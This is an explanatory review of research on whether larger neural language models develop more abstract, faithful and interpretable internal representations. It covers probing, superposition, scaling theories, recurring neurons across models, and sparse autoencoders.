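# Do larger neural networks have more abstract and more faithful internal representations?

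## What do "more abstract" and "more faithful" mean here?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network does some task well. A large language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text. A model's size, or scale, is its number of parameters, not the amount of text or computation used to train it. Larger models usually predict better. A common explanation is that small networks rely on local surface cues, such as a repeated word, while large ones build abstract representations, spread over many units, that match the world more faithfully.

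That account combines several claims, and some can be true of a model while others are false. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because the developers of the leading closed models mostly don't disclose their parameter counts.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in an embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The model's width is the number of entries in a hidden state, and its depth is the number of layers.

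A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes updates and adds them:

new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a later update cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has four learned projection matrices. The query projection turns the current token's state into a vector q, and the key projection turns the state of each token up to that point into a vector k. The head takes the dot product of q with each k, divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and applies a softmax function to get positive attention weights that sum to 1. The value projection turns each token's state into a vector containing the content the head can move. The head averages these value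 vectors using the attention weights, and the output projection maps the average back into the residual stream. Attention weights therefore show where a head took content from, but not what the content was or whether it mattered. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of weight but contribute very little.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the model's width. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

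Suppose a model processes the sentence "The old bridge crosses the river north of the town." Some hidden state may then carry the information that this bridge spans this river, but it is hard to say what would count as showing that it does.

### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is the easiest test to run. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences, labels each sentence by whether its bridge crosses a river, and trains a linear classifier on the states while the model stays frozen. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the states hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes as tests of what is decodable. It says the way to separate what the probe learns from what the model supplies is to use control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

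Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. A drop in performance suggests that the component contributes to that behaviour, but crude ablation can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and then the drop reflects general damage.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The bridge crosses the river" and again on "The bridge crosses the railway". They then copy one hidden state or one head's output from the river run into the railway run and let that run finish. If the model's answer to "What is under the bridge?" shifts from tracks towards water, the copied activation carried information that the answer depended on.

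### Taking the claim apart

A surface cue is a property of the wording that correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it. In the bridge sentence, one such cue is that "bridge" and "river" appear close together. An abstract representation would stay the same for "The river runs beneath the old bridge", for a French translation, and for a row in a table of crossings. It would also have to change for "The old bridge crosses the railway beside the river", which uses nearly all the same words but means something different. This second requirement is needed because a representation that never changed would meet the first.

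Measures of "context" inside a model can fall short of this standard. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, estimated how much of a model's representation space is explained by single tokens, adjacent pairs and adjacent triples. Across models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, pairs and triples explained a larger share of the space in larger models, and single tokens a smaller share. This is a shift towards context, but pairs and triples are still features of the wording. The share explained by none of the three also grew, which could be other information from the training data or, as Conklin allows, an artefact.

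Whether a representation is localised or distributed is a separate question from how abstract it is. A single neuron might respond to river crossings in any language, while a pattern spread over a thousand neurons might encode only the presence of the word "river". Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, is one way a feature can become distributed. Larger models don't necessarily have more distributed representations. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traced three types of circuit (sets of components that jointly perform a task) in six models. The circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values, but diffuse in models of comparable size with ordinary multi-head attention. Six models are not many for separating the effect of attention type from the rest of the training recipe,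 but the result is enough to make it unsafe to assume that a large model's representations are distributed.

"Faithful" has three distinct senses here. A representation is world-faithful if it tracks the property it supposedly encodes. It is causally used if altering it changes the model's output in the expected way. An explanation of an output is faithful if it identifies what produced that output inside the model. Whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer is a separate question.

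Even a good probe can't establish world-faithfulness through correlation alone, because a state can correlate with one property while following another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: if a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, what makes that state stand for "dog" and not for "dog, or horse in poor light"? The bridge example has the same problem. In ordinary text, a bridge mentioned next to a river nearly always crosses it, so a probe trained on that text cannot distinguish "crosses" from "is near" without a case like the railway sentence. Landau and Keren also ask how the rest of the system uses the state, because on the theories they favour, a state's function helps to fix its content. "World" is ambiguous too. If a text places Tower Bridge over the Seine, a state can follow either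 the text or the actual geography, and a study has to specify which one it scores as correct.

In some laboratory settings, researchers can compare a network's representations with a known correct answer. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from an artificial process with three hidden conditions. An ideal predictor of the next symbol has to track how probable each condition is, and Bayes' rule gives those probabilities exactly. A linear probe on the final layer estimated them with an error that shrank roughly as a power law through most of ten million training steps in 16 runs. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the error later rose and then began to level off. The models' representations therefore became more world-faithful for a long stretch of training while their size stayed fixed at about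 142,000 parameters.

The sharpest contrast between probing and causal use comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. From the earliest point, step 1,000, probes separated the two values of a target variable almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state, which is known as steering, and compared the effect on the answer with that of equally large edits in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones. In four combinations from early in training, it moved the answer the wrong way. It moved the answer the right way in only one, and a couple of stray results are expected among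 48 tests at the significance threshold used.

The experiment used the simplest available edit, to one direction at one layer, so the null result does not rule out that the models used the variable through another direction. The near-perfect probe scores should also be treated with some caution, because a property that can be decoded at 0.99 from a barely trained network may be close to a surface feature of the prompts. Still, the probes could read the variable almost perfectly while the edit had no detectable effect, so probe accuracy is not a substitute for evidence of causal use.

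An explanation can be unfaithful even when the representation it cites is correct. Suppose a model answers "the river" when asked what lies under the bridge, a probe finds the crossing encoded in a middle layer, and an analyst credits the answer to that encoding. If ablation then shows that one head copied the word "river" from the sentence, the explanation is unfaithful, although the encoded crossing is correct. Conversely, a model might wrongly encode a river crossing for the railway sentence and answer "water" because of it. That state is causally used but not world-faithful, and an explanation that cites it is faithful.

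### What else changes when size changes

Parameter count never changes alone. The best-controlled public set of models is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for research on training and scaling. Every size saw the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens of it, and the release includes 154 checkpoints per model. Even so, a good deal moves between one size and the next:

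| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 410M | 24 | 1024 | 16 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1B | 16 | 2048 | 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2048 | 16 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2560 | 32 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4096 | 32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12B | 36 | 5120 | 40 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 1B model is shallower than the 410M model, so a trend that depends on depth should show a kink there. Its heads are also unusually wide, with 256 dimensions each, compared with 64 at 410M and 128 at 1.4B. The 2.8B and 6.9B models come close to a clean comparison because they share depth and head count and differ mainly in width, as do the 410M and 1.4B models. For the smallest models, the size labels are misleading, because only 19 million of the 70M model's parameters lie outside its embedding and unembedding matrices.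 Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses.

To separate the effects of width and depth, Conklin compared versions of BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, with different combinations of the two. Widening the model from 128 to 768 dimensions at 12 layers raised the share of contextual information much more than deepening it from 2 to 12 layers at a fixed width. Extra depth mostly raised the share of information that the word labels could not explain. If this also holds for today's models, two networks with the same number of parameters could have different internal representations because one is wide and the other deep.

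Models of different sizes trained on the same data also differ in how much training they get per parameter. Each Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 25 for the largest. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian-first models, found that the larger of two models predicted text better but separated the embeddings of different texts less well. Because the two models also differed in training exposure per parameter, the report warns against treating this result as evidence that larger models necessarily have more collapsed embeddings. The same caution applies when the larger model's representations look better.

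Comparisons across size are harder to interpret in commercial model families. The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* states that the 1B and 3B models trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, with the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as token-level targets. In this process, called distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions as well as the text. Meta's launch announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), adds that the company made both small models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, which removed parts of the network, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. A researcher who compares the 1B, 3B and 8B models to study the effect of size is therefore comparing a model with two smaller ones derived from it. Any similarity in their internals may come from this shared origin, and if the 1B model looks worse, pruning damage could be part of the reason.

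### Comparing models at equal loss

Larger models also finish training with a lower loss, which is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A larger model's representations might therefore be more abstract because it predicts better, however it achieves this, rather than because it has more parameters. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare the models at matched loss, using the finished small model and the checkpoint at which the larger model had the same loss. Any difference that remains needs an explanation other than loss, while a difference that disappears suggests that size had its effect by lowering the loss.

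Models of different sizes mostly perform the same on tasks when their loss is the same. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters with the same corpus, tokenizer and basic architecture, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese datasets. When plotted against loss, the scores of the 1.5B, 6B and 32B models fell on the same curve. On four of the harder datasets, all three sizes answered at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2, and then improved. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports the same consistency across the 3B, 7B and 13B OpenLLaMA models, with and without further training on the task.

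These results are about answers, however, and two networks can reach equally good answers through different internal processes. *Learning to Read Out* notes that models with similar final losses need not be identical. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used simplified datasets to produce models that had the same, statistically optimal loss but performed differently on later tasks. Increasing the model size was one of three ways to get that difference. So size can have an effect that does not show up in the loss, at least once training has made the loss as low as possible.

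Matching models by loss also has practical limits. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that, of the factors it varied, pre-training data most affects how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, so equal loss means little between model families trained on different corpora. Losses also aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, because loss is averaged per token. Within one suite, the larger model reaches the shared loss after fewer tokens, often while its learning rate is still high. The matched models therefore differ in training history, which is why Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

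## Why might extra width change how concepts are stored?

Larger models may have different representations for a geometric reason. Suppose a model gives each property of a text, such as "mentions a bridge" or "is in French", its own direction in the space of hidden states. A hidden state is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. Researchers call the properties features and this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. A later layer can recover a feature's value by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the other features don't affect the result. But a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A typical hidden state has a few thousand dimensions, and language probably has far more features than that.

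A model can still store the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, defines superposition as overlapping directions from which a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without the recovery requirement, the definition would include any set of overlapping directions, even one from which no later layer could extract anything.

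### Six features in three dimensions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition in a very small network, adapted from one that Anthropic researchers described in 2022. Its input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, b is a learned offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x.

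With six features and three dimensions, the network can give each of the three most frequent features its own axis and drop the other three. Or it can keep all six by putting two on each axis, pointing in opposite directions. If only the first feature of a pair is active, with value 1, the dot product is 1 for that feature and −1 for its partner. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is exact. The scheme fails only when both features of a pair are active. If both have value 1, for example, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each.

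Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for one such pair, and the result extends to three. If each feature is independently present with probability p, and has value 1 when present, a network that drops three features and outputs 0 for them has an expected squared error of 3p. A network with three shared axes has an expected squared error of 6p², because both features in a pair are present with probability p², which produces an error of 2. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.03 and 0.0006. Sharing axes gives a lower error than dropping features whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.

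Saving dimensions by storing two features on one axis depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of the shared axis recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear layer could recover well.

### The overlap between random directions

Opposite pairs can accommodate only 2m features. For larger numbers, random directions are a useful baseline. Let u and w be two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. Rotating the whole space leaves their dot product unchanged, so we can rotate it until u lies along the first axis. The dot product is then simply w₁, the first entry of w. Because w has length 1, its squared entries sum to 1:

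w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ² = 1

No axis is special, so all m terms have the same expected value, and that value must be 1/m. Hence

E[(u · w)²] = 1/m

and the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is 1/√m. At a width of 1,024 it is 1/32, or about 0.031. At 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016. Quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap and cuts the squared overlap to a quarter.

Overlaps as small as 0.031 can add up because a hidden state can contain many features at once. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, their combined contribution to the readout has a typical size of √(100/m), where m is the width. For a true signal of 1, this interference is typically 0.31 at a width of 1,024 and 0.16 at a width of 4,096.

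Training can make feature directions overlap less than random ones, but only slightly when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The total squared overlap among d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least d(d − m)/m. For 50,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.0309, compared with about 0.0313 for random vectors. Training can still limit interference by evening out the overlaps, so that no pair of features interferes badly, or by assigning the most overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

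Extra width also raises the number of features that a layer can read at the same time. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and others on the width one fixed linear map needs to read every combination of up to k active features. This width grows nearly as k², but only logarithmically with the total number of features. By that standard, a fourfold increase in width roughly doubles the number of features that can be active together. It could also let the model store far more features, provided few of them are active at once.

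### Superposition and the loss

Liu and colleagues used this geometry to propose why loss falls with model size. They controlled superposition in small networks by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights towards zero. Strong weight decay left the most frequent features with vectors of length about 1 and the rest with vectors near zero. Negative weight decay pushed every vector towards length 1 and produced strong superposition.

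Under weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the features the network had dropped, and was proportional to the sum of their frequencies. How much extra width helped therefore depended on how often the most common of those dropped features occurred. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would remove only about 13% of the loss.

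Under strong superposition, the network represented all the features and the loss came from interference. When feature j is active, the overlap between its direction and that of feature i adds an error to the readout for feature i. The squared error scales with the squared overlap, which is about 1/m for a network of width m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, whatever the exact distribution of feature frequencies. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents for three differently shaped distributions were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, compared with a predicted value of 1. When the frequencies were very skewed, the directions of rare features overlapped heavily and the exponent again depended on the data.

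To test the idea on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a feature and examined the language-model head, another name for the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. They used four open-weight families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a row of non-zero length, although tokens far outnumber dimensions, so the heads must be in superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for the team to fit a line. They then fitted the models' losses on four datasets with the formula

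L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted width exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

Shi and colleagues raise the strong objection that these measurements concern the language-model head and do not identify the mechanism behind loss scaling throughout the network. Token directions can be read straight from the weights, but there is no known list of directions for the features of a middle layer, such as whether a bridge crosses a river. The overlap result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because random vectors produce 1/m as well. Almost any matrix whose rows point in well-spread directions would pass that test, even if interference between them did not limit the model.

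The fit to the losses has a different weakness, which is that it does not isolate the effect of width. Across the model families in Liu and colleagues' study, parameter count grew roughly as m^2.5 and wider models were usually deeper too, so an exponent near 1 for width could reflect the whole increase in size. They acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers rather than from storage, and suggest that the two parts might shrink at similar rates. A more direct test would change the degree of superposition in language models of fixed width, as weight decay did in the small networks, and check whether the loss changed as predicted.

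The theory predicts that the trend should end once the width reaches the vocabulary size. Every token can then have its own perpendicular direction, so the part of the loss due to limited width should depart from the power law and vanish. Current models are well short of that width. The widest Pythia model has 5,120 dimensions, about a tenth of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues add that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent features in language, in which case the power law would continue to larger widths. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because a trend that continued past the vocabulary size could mean that there were more features.

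### Tasks that compete for width

Interference affects how cleanly a model stores its features. Width may also determine which features it stores at all, and Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with a mixture of 32 synthetic regression tasks. All the tasks shared one encoder of width N, and each had its own linear decoder. No two tasks needed the same features. The team proved that the best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

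utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and each has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, and so on. Weighted by task frequency, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, ahead of the common task's fifth feature at 0.04. An encoder of width 4 therefore represents only the common task, and the rare task is first represented at width 5. The narrow encoder could represent the rare task well if trained on it alone. In the experiments, wider encoders learned the infrequent tasks better, and training ten times longer did not reduce the loss further.

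A network also has to retain what it learns about a rare task until that task next appears in the training data. Each batch changes the weights, and examples from common tasks can undo what the network learned from the rare one. Huang and colleagues showed that the size of the update from the common tasks is bounded by how much of those tasks the encoder has yet to capture. A wide encoder captures nearly all of the common tasks, so they soon produce only small updates and stop overwriting the rare features. To check this, the team withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then supplied the missed examples together, which kept its overall frequency the same. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow encoders learned some of the task each time but lost it before the next batch of rare examples arrived, while wide encoders retained enough to keep making progress.

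The same team then used the open OLMo pipeline to pretrain language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The four larger models all had 16 layers, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of width than comparing models in most families, although the number of attention heads also grew. The researchers inserted two artificial tasks, built from 100 randomly chosen tokens, into ordinary training text. In one, the model had to compare two tokens using a hidden ordering. In the other, it had to add them in modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The frequency of task examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

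Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones did, and they answered correctly on pairs of tokens they had not seen in training. In models that had clearly learned the comparison task, the researchers used interventions to find a single direction in the first layer that encoded the ordering. They then measured how well other models represented the same ordering. This representation appeared faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often. When the researchers delivered the same number of examples in widely spaced clumps, the models learned the task less well, as expected from the synthetic experiments.

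Huang and colleagues also compared the weight updates from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the comparison task. Among the first-layer neurons most involved in the task, the cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model. Ordinary text thus disturbed the small model's task neurons at random, but mostly did not disturb the larger model's. Some of this difference is probably due to the 1/m geometry again, since unrelated updates, like unrelated features, are closer to perpendicular in a larger space.

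Huang and colleagues use the standard scaling formula to argue that the small models were not merely undertrained. In that formula, loss is a constant plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with data. Unlimited data removes only the data term, so a small model's loss cannot fall below a certain level, while a large enough model can get below that level with finite data. This argument assumes the formula holds far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it, and the team acknowledge that it may not. They did not test larger or heavily overtrained language models, and they note that showing a model more examples of a task might teach it the task more efficiently than adding parameters.

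The two theories differ on what happens in a narrow model. In the synthetic regression model, the encoder stores some features in perpendicular directions and discards the rest, which resembles weak superposition. Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in the strong regime, where features overlap but remain present. Real models could do both, storing every token in the head but failing to learn an uncommon relation between tokens. In either case, a wider model should have less interference between features and retain more rare ones.

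Cleaner directions and additional rare features do not by themselves make a model's representations more abstract. A wide model could have a very clean direction for "bridge and river appear close together", which is still a surface cue, and many of the rare features it gains could be unusual names or phrases. Extra width might help abstraction indirectly, because a narrow model might lose what it learned from one rare counterexample, such as the railway sentence, before the next appeared. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that retains individual examples for longer can combine them into a more general rule. But the training text must contain enough counterexamples, and the rule must reduce the loss by more than the other features that could use the same space.

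## Do individual neurons and features become clearer in larger models?

If features interfere less with each other in a wider model, more of them may have their own neuron. Each neuron would then respond to fewer unrelated things, so people should find it easier to tell what activates it. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

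### A test with human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on networks that process images. They showed crowd workers two photographs, one with a very high activation for a particular unit of the network and one with a very low activation, and asked which was which. To help them decide, the workers also saw nine other images with very high activations for that unit and nine with very low ones. If the nine high-activation images all contain feathers, for example, a worker can pick the photograph with feathers. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, which would be about half if workers guessed.

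The nine models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The team randomly chose 84 units from each model and had 30 people judge each one. When the guide images were photographs, scores were around 80% for every model, and neither model size nor dataset size made a practical difference. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic guide images, which the team generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, helped people less than photographs did.

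A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the photographs in the main test came from the extremes of each unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile, and scores dropped sharply. When the guide images were synthetic, scores fell almost to chance.

The team chose enough units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller effect of model size. The models also differed in architecture, and the largest was smaller than nearly all the language models in the Pythia suite.

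### Neurons that recur across models

An average over randomly chosen units can hide opposite trends in two groups of neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups by separating neurons that have a counterpart in another model from those that don't. It calls neurons with a counterpart Rosetta neurons. The term comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023), a vision study that found such neurons in models trained for quite different tasks.

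To find matches between two language models, the team ran both on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at every position. Different tokenizers split text in different places, so the team compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers shared. They then correlated each neuron in one model with each neuron in the other, and counted two as a match only if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron. For vision, the team matched image generators with models that analyse images, using 50,000 generated pictures.

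The number of matches followed a power law:

|R| = c·x^α

Here |R| is the number of matched neurons, x is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c and α are fitted constants. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The vision models came from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families and had roughly 80 million to 5 billion. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, in both language and vision.

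An exponent below 1 means that as models grow, the number of matched neurons rises but their share falls. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. If α is 0.5, the number of matched neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.5, or about 7. If α is 0.7, the factor is about 15. Suppose 4,000 of the small model's 40,000 neurons (10%) have a match. The large model would then have about 28,000 matched neurons (1.4% of its total) if α is 0.5, or 62,000 (3.1%) if α is 0.7.

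The fits have R² values around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six model sizes, and a straight line on logarithmic axes often fits so few points well. There is stronger evidence that the matches are real. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions for one model, so that the activations no longer came from the same input, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow steadily with model size. Untrained networks also produced very few matches. Loosening the matching rule increased the count but left the exponent in a narrow range below 1.

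One family of vision models, DINOv3, did not follow the power law. Its developers trained it with a constraint that keeps some intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changed how features are arranged among neurons. If so, the trend depends partly on how a model is trained.

### Selectivity in matched and unmatched neurons

For the language models, the team measured a neuron's selectivity from its output weights, which form the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. They compared this vector with every token's unembedding vector and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is high when a few similarities are far larger than the rest, and about zero when they follow a normal distribution, as they roughly would for a random direction. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess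 kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size, while that of unmatched neurons stayed near zero.

Some of that rise may occur because random similarities between vectors shrink as the space widens. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a similarity of 0.3 with ten of 50,000 tokens and random similarities with the rest. The excess kurtosis of these similarities would be about 1.5 at a width of 1,024 and about 23 at a width of 4,096. The ten tokens would stand out more at the larger width, but the neuron would not have become specific to fewer tokens.

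The measurements on vision models don't have this problem. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, they asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which is accurate enough to compare large groups of neurons but leaves many judgments of individual neurons uncertain.

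A selection effect could contribute to both results. A larger model has more candidates for each best match, so a neuron with a mediocre counterpart is more likely to be excluded. The neurons that remain could be cleaner partly because they were selected from a larger pool. The shuffled and untrained comparisons don't rule this out, since they test whether matches arise by chance. Matching equally sized random samples of neurons from the small and large models would check for this effect directly.

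The matched neurons also became more specialised. In larger Pythia models, a larger share of the texts that most activated them were code or mathematics, although every size had trained on the same data. One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B responded to JavaScript. Using its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also appeared to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 from random selection.

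### Competition for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for a limited supply of clean neurons. Features are ranked by how much they help to reduce the loss, and the feature at rank r has an importance w proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s, which is the amount of variation it contributes to its cleanest neuron divided by the variation from everything else. The network distributes isolation so as to maximise

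Σ w·log(1 + s), subject to Σ s ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a noisy feature helps more than further cleaning an already clear one.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same whichever feature receives it, or the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. The value of that extra isolation is w/(1 + s), so this ratio must be equal for all features with any isolation. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, it follows that

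s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above the cutoff, and zero for the rest. Adding up these scores uses a budget roughly proportional to r₀^β. The cutoff r₀ therefore grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons.

With β = 2 and a cutoff at rank 100, the feature at rank 10 has an isolation score of 99, the one at rank 50 scores 3, and the one at rank 90 scores about 0.2. Quadrupling the number of neurons moves the cutoff to about rank 200 and raises the three scores to roughly 400, 15 and 4. If a neuron can be matched only when its feature scores at least 3, this fourfold increase in neurons doubles the number of matched features from 50 to 100.

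Two models mix poorly isolated features in different ways, so only well-isolated features produce matching neurons. If both models isolate a feature with score s, the expected correlation between their neurons for that feature is s/(1 + s). This is 0.75 for a score of 3 but only 0.17 for a score of 0.2.

The model's exponent is α = 1/β, so the observed values of 0.5 to 0.7 imply that β is between about 1.4 and 2. But nobody has measured β separately, and any α below 1 would fit some value of it. The prediction that matched neurons will become more selective while the others don't is a better test, because it doesn't follow from the fitted exponent. The model also assumes that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so that superposition never ends. It describes the best allocation, which ordinary training may not find.

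### Whether the two studies conflict

Matched neurons could be clearer in larger models even though Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in 2023, because they drew their units at random. If 10% of a small model's units have a match, a sample of 84 would contain about eight of them. If the share falls to 1.4% in a large model, the sample would contain about one. Suppose people scored 95% on matched units and 75% on unmatched ones at both sizes. The average would then drop from 77% to about 75%, far too small a change for the study to detect. Even if people scored 100% on the large model's matched units, its average would still be about 75%.

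The two teams also used different judges and mostly different kinds of vision network, and their size ranges barely overlap. Nobody has yet given the human test to matched and unmatched neurons from the same models, which would test the claim more directly. For now, the evidence suggests that larger models probably contain more clear neurons in total, but that a neuron picked at random from a larger model is no more likely to be clear than one from a smaller model.

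### Features that are not single neurons

Both studies could miss a feature that is spread over many neurons. To find such features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. For a hidden state x, it calculates

z = Ex, x̂ = Dz̃

where E and D are learned matrices and z̃ is a copy of z that keeps only the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Each entry of z is called a latent. Because only a few can be active at once, each tends to specialise in a recurring pattern, and researchers then try to name the pattern from the texts that activate it.

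In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used this method to follow features for academic subjects through the Pythia suite. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice questions through the models and saved the hidden state of each question's last token. Their autoencoder for the 12B model had 512 latents, only one of which could be active per question. A language model labelled each latent from ten questions that activated it, then tried to use the label to predict which of ten other questions would activate it. The team kept the latents whose labels predicted well and assigned them to subjects such as physics or law.

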